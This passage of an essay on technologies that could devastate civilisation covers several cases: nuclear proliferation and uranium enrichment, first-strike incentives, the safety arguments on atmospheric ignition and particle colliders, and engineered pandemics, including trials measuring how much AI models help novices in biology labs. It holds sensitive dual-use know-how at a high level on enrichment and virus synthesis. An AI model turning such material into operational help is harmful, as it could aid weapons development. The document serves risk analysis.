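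No one built the weapon, either. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that real understanding was much harder to pass on. Much of the expertise in a weapons laboratory is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions. A lack of tacit knowledge may have held back some programmes, but a patient team can acquire it. Fissile material is a firmer barrier, because even the most skilled team can't build a weapon without it.

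Governments can guard fissile material, which makes it a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or skill without which nobody can use the technology. The plants that made it in the 1940s were among the largest industrial sites in the world. Governments can't guard published physics in the same way, but because they can guard the material, the failure to keep the design secret has mattered less than people in 1945 might have feared.

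### When uranium was richer

How hard the sorting is depends partly on how much uranium-235 there is to begin with, and this changes with time. Both isotopes are radioactive, but uranium-235 has a half-life of 0.704 billion years and uranium-238 one of 4.47 billion, so the useful isotope disappears faster. Let $R_0$ be today's ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, which is 0.72 to 99.28, or about 0.00725. Then $t$ billion years ago the ratio was

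$$R(t) = R_0 \times \frac{2^{\,t/0.704}}{2^{\,t/4.47}},$$

and uranium-235 made up a share $R/(1+R)$ of all uranium. Two billion years ago, for example, there was 7.2 times as much uranium-235 as there is now, and 1.36 times as much uranium-238. The ratio was therefore about 5.3 times higher, at 0.038, which is a share of 3.7 per cent.

| Billions of years ago | Uranium-235 in natural uranium |
|---|---|
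| 0 | 0.72% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 3.5 | 12% |
| 4.3 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 23% |

Regulators class uranium as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. All the uranium on Earth would have met that definition for the first couple of hundred million years of the planet's history, although weapons programmes have usually enriched theirs much further.

There is physical evidence that richer uranium behaved differently. Cowan, in *A Natural Fission Reactor*, tells how in May 1972 an analyst at a French fuel plant found a sample with slightly too little uranium-235: 0.7171 per cent instead of 0.7202. Investigators traced the discrepancy to the Oklo mine in Gabon, where some ore had as little as 0.44 per cent. The ore was also full of the elements that fission leaves behind. Between 1.7 and 1.9 billion years ago, when uranium-235 made up about 3 per cent of natural uranium,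 groundwater had seeped into a rich deposit and a chain reaction had started by itself. Cowan thinks that a natural reactor needs at least 1 per cent uranium-235, so none could have started in the last 400 million years or so. (He also gives 17 per cent as the share when the Earth formed, but the half-lives put that figure at about four billion years ago.)

A species that arose sooner after its planet's uranium formed would therefore find nuclear weapons easier to make. People appeared about 4.5 billion years into the Earth's history. If a species like ours had appeared two billion years earlier, its natural uranium would have contained 3.7 per cent uranium-235. For that share to be 20 per cent, the species would have had to appear within about 300 million years of the Earth's formation. That is barely long enough for microbes to evolve, so a species would probably find uranium this rich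 only on a planet that formed from much younger uranium than ours did.

Starting from 3.7 per cent uranium-235 would save much of the enrichment work, because enrichment plants have the most material to process in the early stages. Popp and colleagues estimate that a third of the total separation work goes into getting from 0.7 to 3 per cent. For weapons-grade material, the standard formula gives a larger share, nearer two thirds. Reactors would also be easier to build, which would make plutonium easier to produce. The natural reactors at Oklo needed only ordinary groundwater, while the German project depended on heavy water, a rare form of water that only one plant in the world, in Norway, made on a large scale.

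Richer uranium would probably not have brought the first bomb much earlier, because somebody still had to discover fission. Physicists did so at the end of 1938, and it is hard to see how richer ore would have helped them do it sooner. Marie Curie had already worked through tonnes of uranium ore to isolate a trace of radium, so poor ore did not prevent research. If an eighteenth-century naturalist had come across a natural reactor, it might have remained a curiosity, as magnets did for the ancient Greeks. But once fission was known, the Americans managed to test a bomb by July 1945 only by spending enormous sums on fissile material, and richer uranium would have let poorer countries manage without those sums.

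Another objection is that politics holds states back more than cost does. South Africa gave up its weapons and Libya its programme for reasons other than the expense of enriching uranium. The objection is fair for governments, but the cost of the material could decide whether a small group with no industry can build a weapon. Even at a third of the cost, though, an enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge would be far beyond such a group's means.

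Hydrogen bombs, which are much better suited than fission bombs to ruining a civilisation, would also have stayed hard to make. Despite their success, Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible one without testing. Even a large nuclear war might not kill every member of a species, so richer uranium is a weak explanation for a silent galaxy. It is a better example of how a world might become vulnerable to devastation in Bostrom's sense, which requires much less than extinction.

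The last objection is that rich uranium would make reactors easier to build as well as bombs, giving a young civilisation cheap energy and perhaps nuclear rockets for settling other planets. But any reactor running on uranium also produces some plutonium, and a civilisation could easily get the weapon decades before it settled a second planet. If the uranium had been a few billion years younger, there would probably have been more nuclear states, sooner, but still no bombs made from glass and batteries.

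### Better machines, slower programmes

The machines for separating uranium isotopes have improved since 1945. In late 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, stopped its work on gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Centrifuges are now the most economical way to enrich uranium.

Centrifuges have also weakened the chokepoint. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret British and American government studies. Fourteen countries developed centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his work. Centrifuges also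 make a secret programme very difficult to detect, so inspectors can no longer rely on looking for a huge plant like the one at Oak Ridge.

Bombs have not become quicker to build, though one would expect them to have if Kemp is right. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans counts 17 projects in which a government decided to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded when he wrote in 2012, and those took about 17 years on average. Iran's outcome was still uncertain.

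Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that nuclear projects succeed when scientists control their own work, and that they fail in states with weak institutions because leaders can't resist interfering. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. China fits the argument even though it was poor and in turmoil under Mao Zedong. It tested a bomb after nine years, and the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, put expertise ahead of political loyalty and described himself as a servant of the experts. Lack of money doesn't explain the pattern, because the countries that failed had a higher average income per person when they started than those that succeeded.

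The sample is small, and the 17-year average covers a wide range. South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Some of the failures were also partly due to foreign attacks. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and the 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's main effort. Mismanagement is probably a large part of the explanation, but seven failed or unfinished projects are too few to show how large.

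Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their titles suggest. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, but that running a research and development programme remained hard. He expects this difficulty to stop only a small subset of future programmes, citing Libya and possibly Iraq as examples, whereas Hymans expects it to delay or defeat most of them. Kemp adds that most countries able to build a bomb, including Italy and Sweden, have stopped short of doing so because they valued their ties with other countries more or saw no threat that called for one.

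All of this evidence is about states, which matters for the easy nukes worry because a technology that Sweden can master may still be far beyond five people in a rented building. Hymans draws the same conclusion about terrorist groups. However, inspectors can't restrict skill in managing scientists, and if enrichment ever became simple enough not to need a large organisation, bad management would no longer be a safeguard.

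That is presumably why Bostrom's short list of things that altruistic researchers should not work on includes laser isotope separation, which uses finely tuned light to pick out one isotope. The fear is that it could make enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide. Work on it has gone ahead, and on 30 November 2026 the American nuclear regulator, the NRC (2026), licensed what it describes as the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, to recover usable uranium from old stockpiles. *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) puts the project's cost at $1.76 billion and the target for commercial production at 2030, with no final investment decision yet. A plant at that price is far beyond what someone could build in a basement. But a commercial plant has to compete on cost and a secret weapons plant does not, so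 the price is little guide to the smallest plant that a determined government could hide.

The number of nuclear states has stayed low so far. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine, which together had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

### If striking first had paid

A world can still be vulnerable when only nine governments, or only two, can make nuclear weapons. Scarce fissile material limits the number of actors but does not change their incentives. Bostrom calls this case "safe first strike", and he thinks fairly small changes in military technology could have produced it.

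The danger comes from fear on both sides. Suppose that in a crisis a government expects to lose 90 per cent of its population if the enemy attacks first, and 80 per cent if it attacks first itself, because some enemy weapons would survive. If neither side attacks, it loses no one. Counting only its own dead, the government does better to wait unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that an attack is coming (80 divided by 90). Now suppose that a first strike would destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons, so that the government would lose only 5 per cent of its population by attacking first. The threshold falls to less than 6 per cent (5 divided by 90). Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason to expect an attack.

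A secure second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, keeps the threshold for a nuclear attack high. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe both superpowers had such forces by the mid-1960s, and that this made the standoff more stable. Before then, American war plans put much more emphasis on striking the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Missile submarines helped most, because planners thought it practically impossible to find and sink a whole fleet at the start of a war.

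The other ways of protecting a deterrent had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was very expensive and made accidents and unauthorised attacks more likely. Hardened underground silos protect missiles, but a country with enough of these missiles may be able to destroy the other side's weapons, so building them for protection can alarm the other side. Missile launchers that move by road are harder to hit, but the Soviet Union deployed them only in 1985.

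Bostrom's counterfactual removes these protections. In it, submarines can be tracked, and each nuclear explosion destroys weapons over a much larger area, so spreading them out or burying them helps less. Missile launches are also hard to detect, so neither side can plan to fire back before the enemy's missiles land.

He also imagines a world in which land or raw materials are far more valuable. In the actual Cold War, the main attraction of a first strike was relief from the fear of suffering one. In the imagined world, a government might also expect to profit from using nuclear weapons for conquest.

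Even in that scenario, a first strike might not have been safe for the attacker. Smoke from burning cities could have darkened the sky and ruined the attacker's own harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. But war planners at the time largely ignored that possibility, and a mistaken belief that they could win would have been enough to start a war.

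## Could a new technology destroy us by accident?

Some technologies might destroy a civilisation without anyone intending harm, because they carry a danger that their inventors missed. A first strike is different, because even a badly misjudged one requires a government willing to kill. The builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might carry a danger they had missed.

### The bomb and the air

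At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release more energy, and if that heated the neighbouring air enough, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train that summer to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that such a reaction was very unlikely, but he could not rule it out because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

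The best-known version of the calculation is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test, Trinity. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air loses it. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to those X-rays. The physicists called the rate of loss divided by the rate of production the "safety factor". While it stays above one, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

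The 1946 Los Alamos report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" examined whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. Where the physics was uncertain, it used assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor, which is the ratio of losses to gains, was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

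There was also a much larger safety margin than the factor of 1.6, which sounds thin when all life is at stake. To sustain itself, the reaction needs a hot region big enough to stop the fast helium nuclei it produces. In ordinary air, that means a ball about 57 metres in radius. On the report's figures, heating that much air to 100 billion degrees would take over a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, even if none were wasted. The physicists expected a fission bomb to waste at least 99 per cent of its energy. They still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

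In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. For security reasons, nobody told the young physicists who used it exactly why the measurements were needed. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described new computer calculations. In one of them, a simulated 375-megaton explosion set off fusion in the air, but the fusion stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the explosion's energy. Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the air or the sea to sustain the reaction.

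### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The physicists had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and they had treated one of them, lithium-7, as inert. Bostrom reports that it contributed more of the energy than the other, lithium-6. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

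The American weapons physicists got one of these calculations right and the other wrong. Nielsen is glad that the lithium calculation was the wrong one. In the reverse case, which Bostrom calls "Castle Bravissimo", the air can burn, the physicists overlook the reason as easily as they overlooked lithium-7, and life on Earth ends in 1945.

The ignition calculation was less exposed to error than the Bravo prediction, because it was deliberately pessimistic while the Bravo prediction was a best guess. The Bravo yield was 2.5 times the prediction. If fusion in air had released 2.5 times as much energy as the 1946 report allowed for, the margin of 1.6 would have disappeared, but the million-fold shortage of energy would have remained.

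Pessimistic numbers give less protection against a reaction that the analysis leaves out. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 analysis also had such a gap, because it omitted the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission made no difference to whether the air could burn, but the physicists had not checked that in advance.

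### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave the problem a formula. Let $f$ be the chance that the safety argument is flawed, $r$ the chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and $q$ the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

$$(1-f)\,r + f\,q.$$

A safety report gives only $r$. The second term covers the case in which the report's own reasoning is wrong.

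Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and such reports have a serious flaw one time in a thousand. Suppose also that, if this one is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall risk is a thousand times what the report stated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The result depends heavily on the last of the three numbers:

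| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

One flaw in a thousand is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may have a lower error rate, but the designers of Castle Bravo miscalculated its yield even though they knew the stakes were high.

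Compton later recalled that the bomb project would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth was above about three in a million. Historians have reason to doubt the story, but the limit is a useful test. If the calculation had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the risk was below Compton's limit only if the chance of ignition, given a flaw, was under 0.3 per cent. It probably was, since a mistake about the rate of fusion would not have supplied the missing energy, but showing this requires an argument separate from the calculation itself.

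One objection is that uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk. It could for a moderate risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own approach. If there were a 90 per cent chance that the approach was mistaken, the risk in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure.

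The remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments from two teams are not independent if the teams trained on the same textbooks and both believe that lithium-7 is inert.

### Has nature already run the experiment?

Particle colliders have raised similar fears. One was that a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. Another was that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A third was that it might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and leave a universe in which nothing could live.

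Physicists replied that such collisions happen in nature all the time. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can reach. Both are still here, so the collisions must be harmless.

Ord and colleagues describe two repairs that this argument has needed. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, whatever it makes flies on at high speed and may pass through the surrounding matter without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the product may move slowly enough to stay. In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would eventually slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, which would explode. From the observed rate of stellar explosions, they put the risk from the Relativistic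 Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, below one in 500 million a year. But their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

Max Tegmark and Bostrom found the other problem in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Observers would see an intact Earth however dangerous the collisions were, because nobody lives on a destroyed planet. To get round this, they used estimates of when planets formed. If such disasters were common, few planets would last long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the disasters are rare. With this correction, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

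The collider had therefore run for five years on a flawed safety argument, which is good evidence that experts miss such flaws. But the corrected limit on the risk was about 2,000 times lower than the original, so in this case the flaw had not hidden any danger.

Observer selection also weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. We don't depend on distant stars, so we could survive to see black holes destroying them. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this in a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva. They first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron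 stars that astronomers can still see. Evidence of this kind is less useful for judging whether empty space could change its state, because the change would kill observers as soon as it reached them.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes Mangano as referring to probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low. If the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is only one in ten billion, the overall risk is $10^{-13}$, which is still tiny but $10^{27}$ times larger than Mangano's figure.

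### Searching at random and searching with understanding

People sometimes make the same argument about dangerous technologies in general: if there were an easy way to destroy the world, it would have happened by chance already. Nielsen discusses it using the example of ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. If ice-nine were possible, the argument goes, some water would have frozen into it by now.

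He replies that natural processes combine things at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. An object with 200 parts, each of which can be in one of two states, has about $10^{60}$ possible combinations. A random process that tried a billion combinations a second since the Earth formed would have covered about one in $10^{34}$ of them. A designer who understood what each part did might need only a few hundred tries. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. Fission reactors formed naturally at Oklo, where they required only rich ore and groundwater, but as far as anyone knows, no nuclear bomb has ever formed naturally.

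The reply barely weakens the cosmic-ray argument, because a collider smashes particles together as cosmic rays do, without arranging them in a clever way. Batzel's letter makes a similar argument about burning air. Stars have had nitrogen at high temperatures for billions of years, and nobody has seen it burn unexpectedly fast. Stars are also a severe test, since their interiors trap radiation that would escape from air. This natural evidence is reassuring about extreme energies and temperatures, but much less so about anything that takes careful arrangement.

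The reassurance would fail on Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand, where a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that feeds on the carbon dioxide in the air. Its inhabitants could truthfully say that nothing there had ever burned, but only because the oxygen and the spark had never occurred together naturally. A chemistry student could easily combine them. The example assumes that neither lightning nor a meteorite could ignite the sand. Magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide once it is hot enough, so otherwise the sand would have burned long before anybody evolved to study it.

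### Accidents that coordination would not prevent

Bostrom classes accidental destruction by a new technology as type 0, but he excludes some accidents. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's calculations had given a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't. Although any destruction would have been unintended, the race would have been a large part of the cause, so Bostrom puts this case in type 2a, with the safe first strike.

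The real leaders might have been more cautious. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later remark that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But he never had to make that choice when the risk was 1 per cent.

Bostrom counts a disaster as type 0 only if the people involved would have made the same mistake even if they had been able to coordinate. A treaty or a world government could stop a race, but it would have approved a type 0 experiment on the same mistaken advice. A collider disaster comes closer to a pure type 0 case, since no enemy would be forcing anyone to hurry. But Bostrom notes that even then, the people who decide what physics to fund may value its discoveries more than the public does, though the public pays for them and shares the risk.

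The main protection against a type 0 danger is better checking before anyone goes ahead. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. A delay in 1945 would also have helped, because within about a decade physicists had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. But delay helps only if somebody uses the time to test the right assumption, and the designers of Castle Bravo thought they already knew how lithium-7 would behave.

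## How hard is it to cause an engineered pandemic?

Biology is the leading candidate for a technology that is both easy and destructive, because pathogens copy themselves. If each person with a new disease infects two others after an average of five days, new cases double every five days. A single case then leads to about a billion new ones after 30 doublings, or 150 days. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or avoid one another, but whoever released the disease would still need to cause only the first case.

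Bostrom describes two five-person projects, which he calls "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom". The second is more dangerous because a pathogen copies itself. Suppose that 100 such teams try, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. If they are building small nuclear bombs, on average one team will succeed, and most cities will survive. If they are making a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one team will succeed.

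Bostrom stipulates that such a pathogen exists and that five people could make it. Most of the evidence about real biology concerns much less deadly agents, starting with attempts to make weapons, which mostly failed.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, plenty of money and a chief biologist with graduate training in virology. It tried to produce botulinum toxin, and in 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed nobody. The anthrax was a harmless strain, of a kind that vets use in vaccines. By contrast, the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

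For a 2011 study, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum. They attributed much of the difference between the group's results with chemical and biological weapons to tacit knowledge. Written instructions help a chemist more than they help someone who has to grow and spread a living organism. But the researchers didn't find the biological failure very reassuring, and compared groups like Aum to Russian roulette, because a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed.

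The Soviet Union had far more resources. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, and then secretly expanded its own programme to tens of thousands of employees. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the results were poor given the effort. Secrecy kept teams from learning from one another, and managers interfered for political reasons. Much of the skill also belonged to teams that had worked together for years, so a process that worked in one place could fail in another. Hymans gives a similar explanation for why so many nuclear projects failed.

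Even so, the Soviet programme produced weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. So a lack of tacit knowledge can slow a rich state without stopping it, and can stop a well-funded cult at least for a few years.

Neither case is a good test of how hard it is to start a pandemic. Anthrax and botulinum toxin don't spread from person to person, so an attacker has to make a lot of the agent and deliver it to every victim, which was much of the difficulty in both cases. Someone with a contagious agent could skip most of that work. But a contagious agent would probably also infect the attacker's own side, which gives most states and terrorists a reason not to want one.

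### What has become easier

Synthetic DNA cost several dollars per letter of genetic code in 2000 and now costs less than ten cents. Scientists have also published the genomes of most well-known viruses. In 2002, researchers in New York State built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence without starting from a natural sample. Until then, a government could control access to a virus by guarding the freezers that held it. Synthesis lets people obtain a virus without access to those freezers, so controlling access now depends more on the companies that make DNA.

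In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues that thousands of people already have the skills to assemble a virus from synthetic DNA, but mostly lack a reliable way of knowing which viruses would cause a pandemic. Some researchers search for such viruses, hoping to prevent outbreaks. Esvelt thinks that if they identified one and published its genome, they would give thousands of people the ability to start a pandemic. In Sotos's formula, $E$ would jump from almost zero to thousands.

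The argument depends on how well anyone can identify a pandemic virus in advance. Laboratory tests can show that a virus infects human cells, but not how well it would spread through a population already exposed to related viruses. Many viruses on a list of suspected pandemic viruses would probably fail to spread widely. That would lower an attacker's odds, though perhaps not by enough to make the list safe to publish.

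Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) directly criticise Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest kind of misuse requires only the easier skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering organisms.

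Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, which exists to reduce biological risks, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They are persuasive about individual skills but have a weaker answer to the Soviet experience, where trained people with plenty of equipment struggled to make separate skills work together.

AI can now also design simple viruses. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo, an AI model trained on DNA sequences much as chatbots are trained on text, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. The researchers used an existing virus with a very small genome as a template, and they had the expertise to build and test the designs themselves. Evo's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans,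 animals and plants from its training data. Still, these were the first working viruses made from whole genomes designed by AI, so future attackers may not be limited to viruses found in nature or described in published research.

### Measuring what AI adds

In early 2025, AI models began to beat virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in laboratory experiments, often with an image. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the leading model got 43.8 per cent right and the virologists 22.1 per cent. The review also cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based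 tasks.

None of this involved hands-on laboratory work, and until recently the trials that did had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger one, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory, using harmless materials, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and how to use AI.

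| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast success in the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Actual success in the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Success in growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI users did get further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

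The trial gives little sign that a gain of 1.4 times per step would compound over a long project. Compounding over five independent steps would produce a gain of more than five times, but the estimate for the whole core sequence of three tasks was only 1.3 times.

The trial was also easier than reality in some ways. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Still, five people finished the core tasks without help from AI, which gives some support to Jia and colleagues. The cell-growing result also gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group managed a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

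### Why good test scores may not help at the bench

Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice often doesn't know which details matter, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are much easier to copy from a video than from text. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. By the end, the people with AI thought it had helped them less than they had thought in the second week, while the people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

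*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that some people failed because they began the practical work with the wrong approach. Hands-on skill may therefore not be the main barrier, and better models could still make a difference. One task began with a choice that could be made entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 succeeded (21 per cent). But many of the 56 had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones, often after a model gave them bad advice. Only 29 began the practical work with an approach that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did.

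Some of those 29 were probably more careful or more able than the rest, so 41 per cent may be too high for everyone else. But if bad advice held people back as well as poor manual skill, better models will help more. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several mistakes the 2025 models made, and handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore give a quite different result.

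### What the developers report

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in its risk assessments. A model passes the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It passes the second if it could replace the rare specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. When the company assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it said it was hard to be sure whether the model had passed the first threshold, so it treated the model as having passed. It judged that the model had not passed the second.

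Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the virology test, while experts averaged 22 per cent. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with it rated its usefulness at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. They also found that it got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and understated obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others left them in their plans. This fits the trial with novices and suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners.

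By contrast, a defensive exercise run by Anthropic is evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise in at least some kinds of planning. Teams of biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Some teams included experts on plant disease, and others had only general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, the exercise involved only five biologists, and they produced only plans on paper.

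Anthropic is less sure about the second threshold than it used to be. For Mythos 5, an earlier model, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two versions of Anthropic's November release. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research must apply for access to Mythos. Both versions use the same underlying model, so anyone who defeated the safeguards or stole the model would have all of its abilities.

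The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer, small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial is limited evidence for this. The sample was too small for statistical significance, one participant's result was an outlier, and writing a plan in five hours is very different from doing months of laboratory work with a model to answer questions.

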